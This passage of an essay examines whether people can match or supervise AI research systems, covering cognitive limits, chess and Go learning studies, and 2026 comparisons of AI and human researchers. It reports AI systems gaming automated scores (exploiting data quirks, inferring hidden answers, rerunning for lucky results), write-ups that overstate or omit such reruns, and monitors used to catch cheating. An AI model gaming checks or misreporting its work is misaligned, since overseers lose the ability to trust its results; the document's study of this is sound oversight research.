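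Scientists do seem to benefit from thinking they are not aware of. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that the solution to a problem about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he was not consciously working on it. Nobody knows how much processing preceded that moment, and 10 bits a second may badly underestimate it. The objection is weaker when people have to work with others, because Poincaré could share the proof only as fast as he could write it down and his colleagues could read it.

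The estimate also doesn't measure the quality of a thought. A low rate limits how many choices a person makes in a day, but some of those choices may be excellent. Ten bits are enough to choose one hypothesis out of 1,000, and the right choice could save a laboratory years. Jiang adds that a short sentence can convey a great deal to a listener who shares the speaker's knowledge.

People also follow only one train of thought at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them together would be a great advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought may have inherited this limit from early nervous systems, which steered animals towards food and only had to choose one direction at a time. That would connect premise 2 to premise 1, but it is speculation, and Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people cannot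 have many thoughts in parallel. Developers of AI research systems can run as many copies in parallel as they can pay for.

Brain implants probably won't raise this limit much. Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink aims to give people a faster connection to computers because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that such a connection would still carry about 10 bits a second, and say Musk could just use a telephone. One implant they discuss decodes intended speech at up to 62 words a minute. That could transform the life of someone who cannot speak, but it is half the typist's rate. Jiang expects better implants to bring further gains, but thinks large gains would depend on how quickly a person forms the next intention. Premise 2 therefore looks true for speed.

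### Whether some truths are beyond human understanding

Some philosophers believe there are facts no person will ever understand, however long they have. Colin McGinn calls this limit cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. A monkey cannot grasp what an electron is, and another fifty years of life would not help it. McGinn thinks it would be odd if humans were the one species without such gaps.

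McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People learn about their experiences by introspection and about brains by observation, and neither method lets them observe both. McGinn argues that neither can supply the concept that would connect the two. He thinks the connection is natural but that human minds are not equipped to understand it.

Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction in *Reflections on Language* (1975) between problems, which people can hope to solve, and mysteries, which lie outside their abilities. He reasoned from his theory of language, which holds that children can learn a grammar from patchy evidence because they are born with strong expectations about what a grammar can be like. Those expectations would also prevent them from learning a very different kind of language. If scientists rely on inborn expectations in the same way, they may never think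 of some true theories.

It is reasonable to argue that mysteries could exist, but there is little evidence that scientists have reached one. In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu quotes a 1983 interview in which Chomsky suggested that physics and mathematics might already be running into genetic limits. Chomsky had noticed very bright students choosing biology, where there were still discoveries "within the range of an intelligent human being". But students also follow money and fashion, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem about a decade later. Hsu also writes that Albert Einstein and Max Planck worried that people might be unable to understand atomic physics. Undergraduates now study quantum mechanics, although physicists still argue about what it means.

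In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch takes the opposite view, that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that has an explanation. Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, starts from the fact that any computer above a fairly low level of complexity can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. He thinks that minds able to create new explanations likewise differ only in speed and memory, and that people can extend both with machines. On this view, a monkey's failure to understand electrons is no guide to human limits, because monkeys do not create explanations.

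Deutsch's argument assumes that understanding is a kind of computation that any universal machine could perform. McGinn could accept everything Deutsch says about computers and still deny that people can form every concept a good explanation might need. It is hard to see what observation would settle this, because an unsolved problem looks much the same whether it is beyond human understanding or merely difficult.

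### Following every step

In principle, a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation, including the one that led an AI system to its conclusion. This is a popular version of the universality argument, but in practice the computation would take far longer than a human lifetime. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one fragment of a word. At one operation a second, a person would complete 288 million in an 80,000-hour career, so the fragment would take about 700 careers.

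Even a person who lived long enough to follow every step might learn little from doing so. In Yudkowsky's example, someone simulates von Neumann's thinking by hand without understanding linear algebra. Checking that each line follows from the one before doesn't, by itself, enable a person to explain which assumptions the result depends on or what would happen if one of them were false. Such checking may be enough for a proof, and a computer can do it too, but a research project also involves choices about what to measure and what to ignore.

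So people could be universal explainers and still be unable to understand an AI system's work in time to act on it. That depends on whether someone can turn the work into an explanation that people can take in a few chunks at a time and learn in months rather than centuries. Scientists have often done this, as when Isaac Newton's laws replaced long tables of planetary positions with a few lines of mathematics. But a short explanation may not always exist. A network with billions of parameters might mark a scan as cancerous because of the sum of millions of small influences, with no simpler accurate explanation.

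### What tools and teaching change

Writing is probably the most important way to get around the limits of working memory. Few people can multiply 4,738 by 2,965 in their heads, but anyone who has learned long multiplication can do it on paper. The paper holds the intermediate results, so the person only has to deal with two digits and a carry at a time.

Good notation also helps by making bigger chunks. When James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in 1865, it had 20 equations. In the 1880s Oliver Heaviside rewrote the core of it as four, using symbols that treat a quantity with three components as one thing. The physics was the same, but a student could now keep all four equations in mind at once.

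Teaching passes these chunks on. Calculus occupied the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century, and many teenagers now learn it at school. But each generation also has more to learn before it can add to a field, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Jones (2009) found that American inventors were getting their first patents later in life, specialising more and working in larger teams. We would expect this pattern if education can increase what people understand but cannot make them learn much faster.

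Specialists get round this by dividing the work. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, had more than 5,000 authors, and none of them could have checked all of it alone. A team can know far more than any member, but its members still communicate at the speed of speech or reading. The number of possible one-to-one conversations also grows quickly, from 45 among 10 people to 4,950 among 100. Much of the work depends on trusting colleagues' calculations that nobody else on the team has repeated.

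Computers have removed the limit on calculation almost completely. People still have to decide what to calculate and make sense of the answer. Graphs help because people recognise shapes much faster than they can work through a column of numbers. All these aids make people better at research, but they may not close the gap with AI research systems, because those systems can use them too. A language model can write notes, run code and divide a project among copies of itself.

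### Learning from programs that play better

Board games directly test whether people can learn from a machine that has surpassed them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network converts each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in this list, *v*. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred (*z*⁺) with weaker lines it had considered (*z*⁻), and looked for the simplest direction that satisfied this condition at every step:

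*v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻*

They required, roughly, that the concept be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected ones. For plans that work by avoiding something, they required it to be at most as strong.

This gave the researchers many candidate concepts, some of them already familiar to people or useful in only one position. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked the rest for novelty by comparing how well AlphaZero's games and human games could account for each concept, and removed 27.1% of them.

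The grandmasters, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. This seemingly wasteful detour drew the pawn forward, which exposed the black king and made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster had missed this, and called the idea "clever" after seeing the calculations. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles on this concept and two in the last four.

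The result is encouraging, but each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 puzzles in a phase, so the smallest improvement amounts to one extra puzzle solved. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that practised without AlphaZero's explanations, and they acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. One grandmaster solved a puzzle on another concept before the lesson, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle because it seemed to leave the opponent ahead in material.

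The experiment shows that grandmasters can probably learn some of the ideas that an AI system selected as teachable. Because of this filtering, it doesn't show that they can learn most of what AlphaZero has learned. The filtering discarded 97.6% of the candidates, but that figure doesn't measure how much people cannot learn, because many of the discarded candidates may not have been worth teaching.

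Evidence from Go covers far more people over a much longer period. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and scored it as follows:

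quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's choice gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's choice gave 52%, the move scored 97.

The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. On average, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points, and moves that made a sequence new improved by about 1.1. New moves were about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones before the programs arrived, and about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

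Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memorising would not help. They found it in the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in moves 21 to 50, when about 99% of games had already reached a sequence nobody had played before. So professionals seem to have learned something general about good play.

The study compares play before and after one event and has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in the game could have contributed to the improvement. The researchers leave open whether novelty caused it. KataGo's evaluations are also imperfect. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat it in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding its stones in a way it failed to recognise as dangerous. Another program had discovered this serious weakness, and Pelrine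 learned to exploit it even though he could never match KataGo in ordinary play.

Neither study shows that people can keep up with AI systems in open-ended research. The professionals got better at Go without catching up with the programs. In chess and Go, a player who doubts a strange move can play it out and see whether it works, whereas testing a strange scientific theory may take years of experiments. The grandmasters could safely treat AlphaZero's choices as correct because it had proved its strength in games, but the same kind of lesson from an AI research system could teach people a wrong idea.

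### Which limits affect matching and which affect supervising

Speed is the biggest obstacle to people matching AI research systems. A scientist with one train of thought cannot produce as much as a system that runs in hundreds of copies, even if each of the scientist's ideas is just as good. Where good ideas are scarce, people could still outperform these systems by having more valuable ones. But in research that rewards trying many possibilities, premise 2 strongly supports the first conclusion.

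A supervisor has less need for speed, because a choice between "continue" and "stop" is only one bit of output. The hard part is reading enough to choose correctly. When there is a lot of work to review, that depends on how many reviewers there are and how they sample the work, as well as on each reviewer's ability.

Working memory may be a bigger problem for supervisors. They have to check whether the parts of a project fit together, which they can do only if the work breaks into pieces they recognise. Developers could train a system to present its work that way. But an explanation simple enough to follow may leave out the interaction that makes the conclusion wrong, and the supervisor could not tell this from the explanation alone.

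If McGinn and Chomsky are right about human limits, people could never match a system that works with concepts no human can grasp. They could still supervise some of its work by checking the results. Doctors began prescribing aspirin in 1899 and could see that it lowered fevers, although nobody knew how it worked until John Vane explained its main effect in 1971. Results are a much poorer guide when harm takes decades to appear, or when the first clear sign of a mistake is irreversible damage.

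## How AI research systems compare with human researchers

The best test of the first conclusion, that AI research systems will outperform people at research, is to give both the same problem and compare the results. Several groups tried this in 2026. The systems clearly beat people on problems that could be scored quickly and automatically, but fell well short of good human work on more open problems, even though they could do nearly all of the programming.

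### The weak-to-strong task

Anthropic's first experiment used a problem OpenAI researchers posed in 2023: how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model represents human supervisors, and the strong model represents a future AI system more capable than they are.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak model with half a billion parameters and a strong one with four billion. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies is better. The weak model labels a set of examples and gets many wrong. If the strong model is trained only to copy those labels, it learns the mistakes too. But the strong model has already learned a good deal about what makes a reply helpful, so a clever training method can use that knowledge to work out which labels to trust.

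The score is called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

*PGR* = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak model's accuracy, "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and "result" is the strong model's accuracy after training only on the weak model's labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that gets the strong model to 64.6% recovers 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.23. A method that gets it to 79.4% recovers 19.4 points, a PGR of 0.97.

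The accuracies in this example are invented, but 0.23 and 0.97 are the scores that the human researchers and the AI systems achieved.

### Nine copies of Claude and two researchers

In one study, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings and code, reached 0.97 within five days. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including computing.

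One of the unusual ideas, which scored 0.75, uses the strong model's internal representation of each example. A label is more likely to be right if examples that the model represents in similar ways have received the same label. The method ranks the examples on this and a few related measures, keeps the top half, and trains the strong model on those alone.

But the comparison was uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the systems' total. They were tuning existing methods, while the copies of Claude could invent new ones. The copies could also submit predictions for scoring any number of times, which let them adapt their methods to the test. The 0.97 figure therefore probably overstates their performance. Still, matching a system also means matching its speed and cost, and one person would need 20 weeks of full-time work to put in 800 hours.

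Not all of the ideas worked elsewhere. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to judging answers to mathematics problems and computer programs. One worked on both tasks. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before any training, which were much worse for code. The researchers also tried one of the high-scoring ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's score rose by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they asked the model for its guesses in the wrong way, but they did not test this.

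The copies of Claude also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the lucky results of repeated runs, and worked out some of the hidden answers from the scores they received. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the copies found others. The researchers had chosen the chat task for the main contest because it was the hardest to cheat at, so the copies' success depended partly on people designing a score that was hard to raise by cheating.

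### Twenty-eight researchers and ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, involved many more people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. For each fault, five copies of Claude spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, the type of chip most AI models run on.

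The score works much like PGR. On each test, it measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. Each fault had three to five tests, and the overall score was their geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the product of the scores. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the gap has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method gained nothing by fixing two tests and ignoring the third. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

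The 28 human researchers each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers earned $150 an hour, while a copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour in model use.

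However, the people could not test their ideas or revise them after seeing the results, which is a severe handicap in a field where first attempts often fail. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Someone who had seen their idea fail this way might have been able to fix it in an afternoon.

Claude tried roughly 150 methods for each fault, and Chen and colleagues compared the best of them with the human ideas. The best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is. If all 150 methods had a true score of 50 and random error had a standard deviation of 5 points, we would expect the highest result to be about 63. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

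Claude's success was not all luck. On tests Claude never saw, the top method for each of the ten faults still beat the untrained model, although that is easier than beating a person. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The size of Claude's lead depends on which human ideas it is compared with. On deception, according to Anthropic's short account of the study, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, even though Claude had more than 150 attempts and the researcher had one.

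People could not have rerun all 1,601 methods that Claude proposed, so Chen and colleagues made it write a "mini-paper" about each one before testing it. Claude had to explain the idea, discuss at least five related works, and describe the data and training settings. The software locked the text before any results came in, so Claude could not make up a justification afterwards.

A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and blocked methods that broke the rules, such as training on test questions. Another monitor rejected any mini-paper that did not match its code or left out a detail needed to repeat the work.

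These measures made the research readable, but at ten minutes each, the mini-papers would still take one person 267 hours to read, or nearly seven working weeks. The check for cheating, which also relied on Claude, found 39 cases, or 2.4% of the methods. Most involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the check caught most of the cheating, because Claude still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

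In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 came close to a professional team's result, but it was working specifically to improve the audit result, while the team had to produce a model for general use.

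### Optimisation speed and research judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compares how well Claude and people carry out experiments and choose them. In its standard test of the first skill, the company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

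These multiples depend on how inefficient the original program was, and they do not mean that anyone can now train a large model 52 times faster. A person given a month would presumably achieve well over a fourfold speedup, but the gap is so large that people have little hope of matching the systems at this kind of work.

Skill at choosing experiments is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

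But Anthropic had picked these moments because the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. We can combine the two figures if we assume that both apply to Mythos Preview and that every moment belongs to one group or the other. Let *p* be the share of moments when the person chooses badly. The model wins more than half the time overall only if:

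0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) > 0.5

This requires *p* to be above 0.68, so researchers would have to choose badly at more than two-thirds of such moments, which seems high. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence for the first conclusion than the 64% itself, because it suggests that judgement is improving along with other abilities.

### Longer and more open projects

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a much harder test. It measures whether an AI system can make a discovery as good as one in a successful human paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results. The human paper presented Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither Anthropic's Fable 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had seen that paper. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, without internet access,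 to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing one.

Only GPT-5.6 Sol made any progress. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. The method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the random variation. Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, though these did very little. Anyone using such a system for research would have to check all of its work, which takes away some of the benefit of its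 speed.

Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of remembering the paper's details and had probably seen it in training, but they still fell short of its results. Astra did best, using a partial reconstruction of the human technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments.

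The same pattern of capable programming and poor decisions appears in a study of even more open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Claude had six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed Claude's papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

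Claude read the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. The human researchers found its first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas. But it dropped the most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

In the other project, Claude tried a few of the model's internal signals, found that they did not work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion a huge leap. AI reviewers criticised many of the weaknesses that the human experts later identified, and Claude's own reviewing process rejected every draft. Claude responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, and finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent. A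 human researcher with a rejected draft and money left would probably have tried something else.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But they published the reviews, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. That model used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

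Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 4.8 took part in two of these comparisons. It beat 28 researchers at finding fixes for measurable faults but failed to write an acceptable paper on an open question. Since the model was the same, the difference must come mostly from the tasks and how people set them up.

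| Comparison | Human side | Grading | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wen and colleagues** | Two researchers, seven days | Automatic score | AI 0.97, people 0.23 |
| **Chen and colleagues** | 28 researchers, no revisions | Automatic scores on several tests | AI ahead on all seven faults |
| **Anthropic, program speed** | A skilled person, four to eight hours | Running time | AI 52 times faster, person 4 times |
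| **Anthropic, next step** | Researchers in real sessions | AI judge with hindsight | AI better 64% of the time where the person chose badly, about 20% where the person chose well |
| **Owen and Bye** | One successful published technique | Automatic score, checked by people | AI achieved 15% of the human gain |
| **Kirgis and colleagues** | Authors of two papers | Expert review | Experts rejected both AI papers |

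AI systems generally do best when software can grade each attempt. If scoring is quick, a system that cannot tell which of 150 ideas is good can try them all and keep the best. Developers can also train models on similar tasks beforehand. Without a score, the system has to judge whether a result is convincing and when to give up on an approach, which Claude did badly in the open-ended projects. The first conclusion is therefore already true for many crisp tasks, including some mathematical proofs, but the evidence does not yet support it for fuzzy ones.

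InnovationEval does not fit this explanation neatly, because the systems did poorly even though it had a clear numerical target. One likely reason is the computing time each attempt needs. In the August study, a method took about half an hour on one processor, so 3,000 processor-hours would have allowed about 6,000 attempts. Training techniques like the one in InnovationEval usually need much longer runs, so far fewer attempts are possible and choosing them well matters more.

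InnovationEval also used an unusually strong human baseline. Epoch AI compared the systems with a technique that had already succeeded, and most human researchers with the same resources would probably have fallen short of it too. The systems' failure to match one good discovery therefore does not show how they compare with a typical researcher. Fable 5's score calls for particular caution because Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

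It is unclear how much progress in AI depends on the kind of judgement the systems lack. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, systems could do most AI research even if they never chose a good research question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

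Wen and colleagues go further and ask whether research needs taste at all, if taste just means picking directions that turn out well. Trying many directions might work equally well. This is plausible when an attempt costs a few dollars and takes an hour, but much less so in medicine, where a trial can take years and nobody can run 150 of them to see which drug works.

### What people add to a team

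The comparisons so far have been between people and AI systems, but most researchers now use AI in their work. People also chose the problems and designed the scoring in both Anthropic studies, and laboratories report that people still steer much of their research. A person might therefore improve an AI system's work even if they cannot match it.

The best-known evidence on combining people with AI predates today's systems. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better.

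It is easy to see how a person can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI system gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time replaces a fifth of its answers at random. The team's accuracy is:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%

A person reviewing an AI's answers helps only by replacing the ones that are likely to be wrong, so they need some ability to recognise them. In the experiments, people often relied on the AI when it was wrong and overruled it when it was right.

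Research differs from most of the tasks in those experiments. Many of the tasks asked for a single decision, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly in tasks of that kind. Tasks that involved creating something looked more promising. Very few of the experiments let people and AI divide the work in advance, as a research team normally would to use their different strengths. For example, a scientist could choose the question and decide when to abandon an approach, while the system wrote the code and ran the experiments.

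More recent evidence shows that people get more done with better AI, but not how much the people contribute. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that adapts a language model to a new task. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. Because every participant worked with AI, the speed-up measures the difference between the two models, and Fable 5 might have done as well alone.

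The Anthropic studies directly tested one human contribution, assigning research directions, and reached opposite results. In the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude a different research direction each and let nine others choose their own. The copies with assigned directions improved faster and reached a higher score. The others soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own predictions.

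In the August study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let Claude choose its own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. They also gave each of five copies of Claude a different human idea. This made the search more varied at first, but within about 20 methods the added variety had disappeared and the copies were using the same family of approaches as the other runs.

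One possible explanation is that Opus 4.8 needs less guidance than Opus 4.6. But the type of guidance also differed. Wen and colleagues gave their systems vague directions and let them work out the details, whereas Chen and colleagues gave Claude a complete method to implement faithfully before changing anything. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had found that very specific ideas, written by Claude, led to much worse results than vague directions. The August result comes from far more runs than that earlier experiment, which compared only one team of each kind, so it is better evidence about detailed human ideas. It does not show that broad direction is useless.

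The August comparison also does not show that Claude could do without human research, because every run began with a review of published work, most of it by people. On sycophancy, 98% of Claude's methods used a single published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the forum where copies of Claude shared their results also lowered the share, from 23.3% to 17.1%. These differences come from single runs and could be partly noise, but they suggest that AI systems, like human scientists, do better when they can build on other researchers' work.

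Claude may also be able to go beyond published techniques when asked. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues allowed only methods that another model judged surprising. The winning method for sycophancy then scored 64 out of 100 for novelty, up from 39, while the human ideas scored 36. The new method did better on the main score but worse on the behavioural audit. It is also unclear how far to trust one AI model's judgment of another's originality.

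In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that developers should aim to build AI that is good at doing research with people, rather than AI that improves itself without them. Developers would measure and train the skills that joint research requires, such as choosing problems, designing experiments and working out why experiments failed. People would get better at research as the systems did. Weston and Foerster expect this approach to produce faster progress, because people and AI have different strengths, and to be safer, because people would continue to understand and influence the work.

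The weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found support the first part of this argument. A person who spent ten minutes a day on the persona project could have told Claude to go back to its abandoned hypotheses and spend the rest of its money. No one has yet tested whether a human partner helps in this way, but the experiment would be fairly easy. Researchers could give the same questions to Claude alone and to Claude with a part-time human partner, and have experts grade the papers without knowing which had human help.

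The benefit of pairing people with AI systems may not last. In 2005 two amateur chess players with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, mainly because they were skilled at deciding which program to trust and what to ask it. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner can add very little. If the same happens in research, a laboratory that insists on human partners will eventually work more slowly than one that does not, and competition will push it to drop the requirement.

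Weston and Foerster's safety argument holds even if people don't make the research better, because someone who helped choose an experiment knows what it was meant to find out and is more likely to notice when the result answers a different question. A laboratory might reasonably accept slower research in return for better supervision. But a person who has approved all of the AI's suggestions for six months without understanding them could supervise no better than someone who saw only the final paper.

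## Whether checking research is easier than doing it

Premise 4 is that supervising research takes about as much ability as doing it. For some problems this is plainly false. To find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8051, a person could divide 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, which is 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Anyone given this answer can confirm it by multiplying 83 by 97.

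The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check the factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this.

In mathematics too, checking a result can be much easier than finding it. In 2019 Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture, a statement about functions of zeros and ones that had been open for about 30 years. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson estimated that finding the proof was hundreds of thousands or even millions of times harder than fully understanding it.

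### What NP says about checking

Computer scientists describe this gap using a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has some evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is in NP, with 83 as the evidence. So is "Can this university fit its exams into ten slots without any clashes?", because a clerk can check a finished timetable student by student.

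The definition does not cover "no" answers, so there may be no short way to show that no timetable works. Research has the same imbalance. In the open-ended study by Kirgis and colleagues, Claude tried a few of a model's internal signals and concluded that none would work. One good test could have confirmed a signal that did work, but someone would have to repeat and extend the search to check Claude's conclusion.

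Another class, P, contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without any evidence. The P versus NP problem asks whether the two classes are the same. Most experts believe they are different, which would mean that some answers are harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Theorists had treated this as a warm-up for the main problem since the 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

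Whether P equals NP matters less to supervision than it might seem, because a supervisor needs checking to be easy, and for questions in NP it is easy by definition. If P did equal NP, answers would be easier to find and no harder to check.

The definition leaves open which research questions belong to NP. "Does this theorem have a formal proof of at most a million lines?" belongs there, if we measure the checking time against the length of the proof. "Is this drug safe?" becomes a mathematical question only once someone decides what would count as evidence. Some supervision methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a judge, are meant to make questions beyond NP checkable too.

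### How a proof checker works

A formal proof includes every step, including the ones that a proof in a journal leaves for expert readers to fill in, so a computer program can check it. AI systems usually write formal proofs in Lean, a language created by Leonardo de Moura.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, and then:

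2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*)

The result is twice a whole number, so it is even. Lean expands this argument into basic logical steps, each of which must follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks them one at a time. It accepts the equation above because it follows from the distributive law. If the right side were 2(*ab*) instead, no rule would justify the equation and the kernel would reject the proof.

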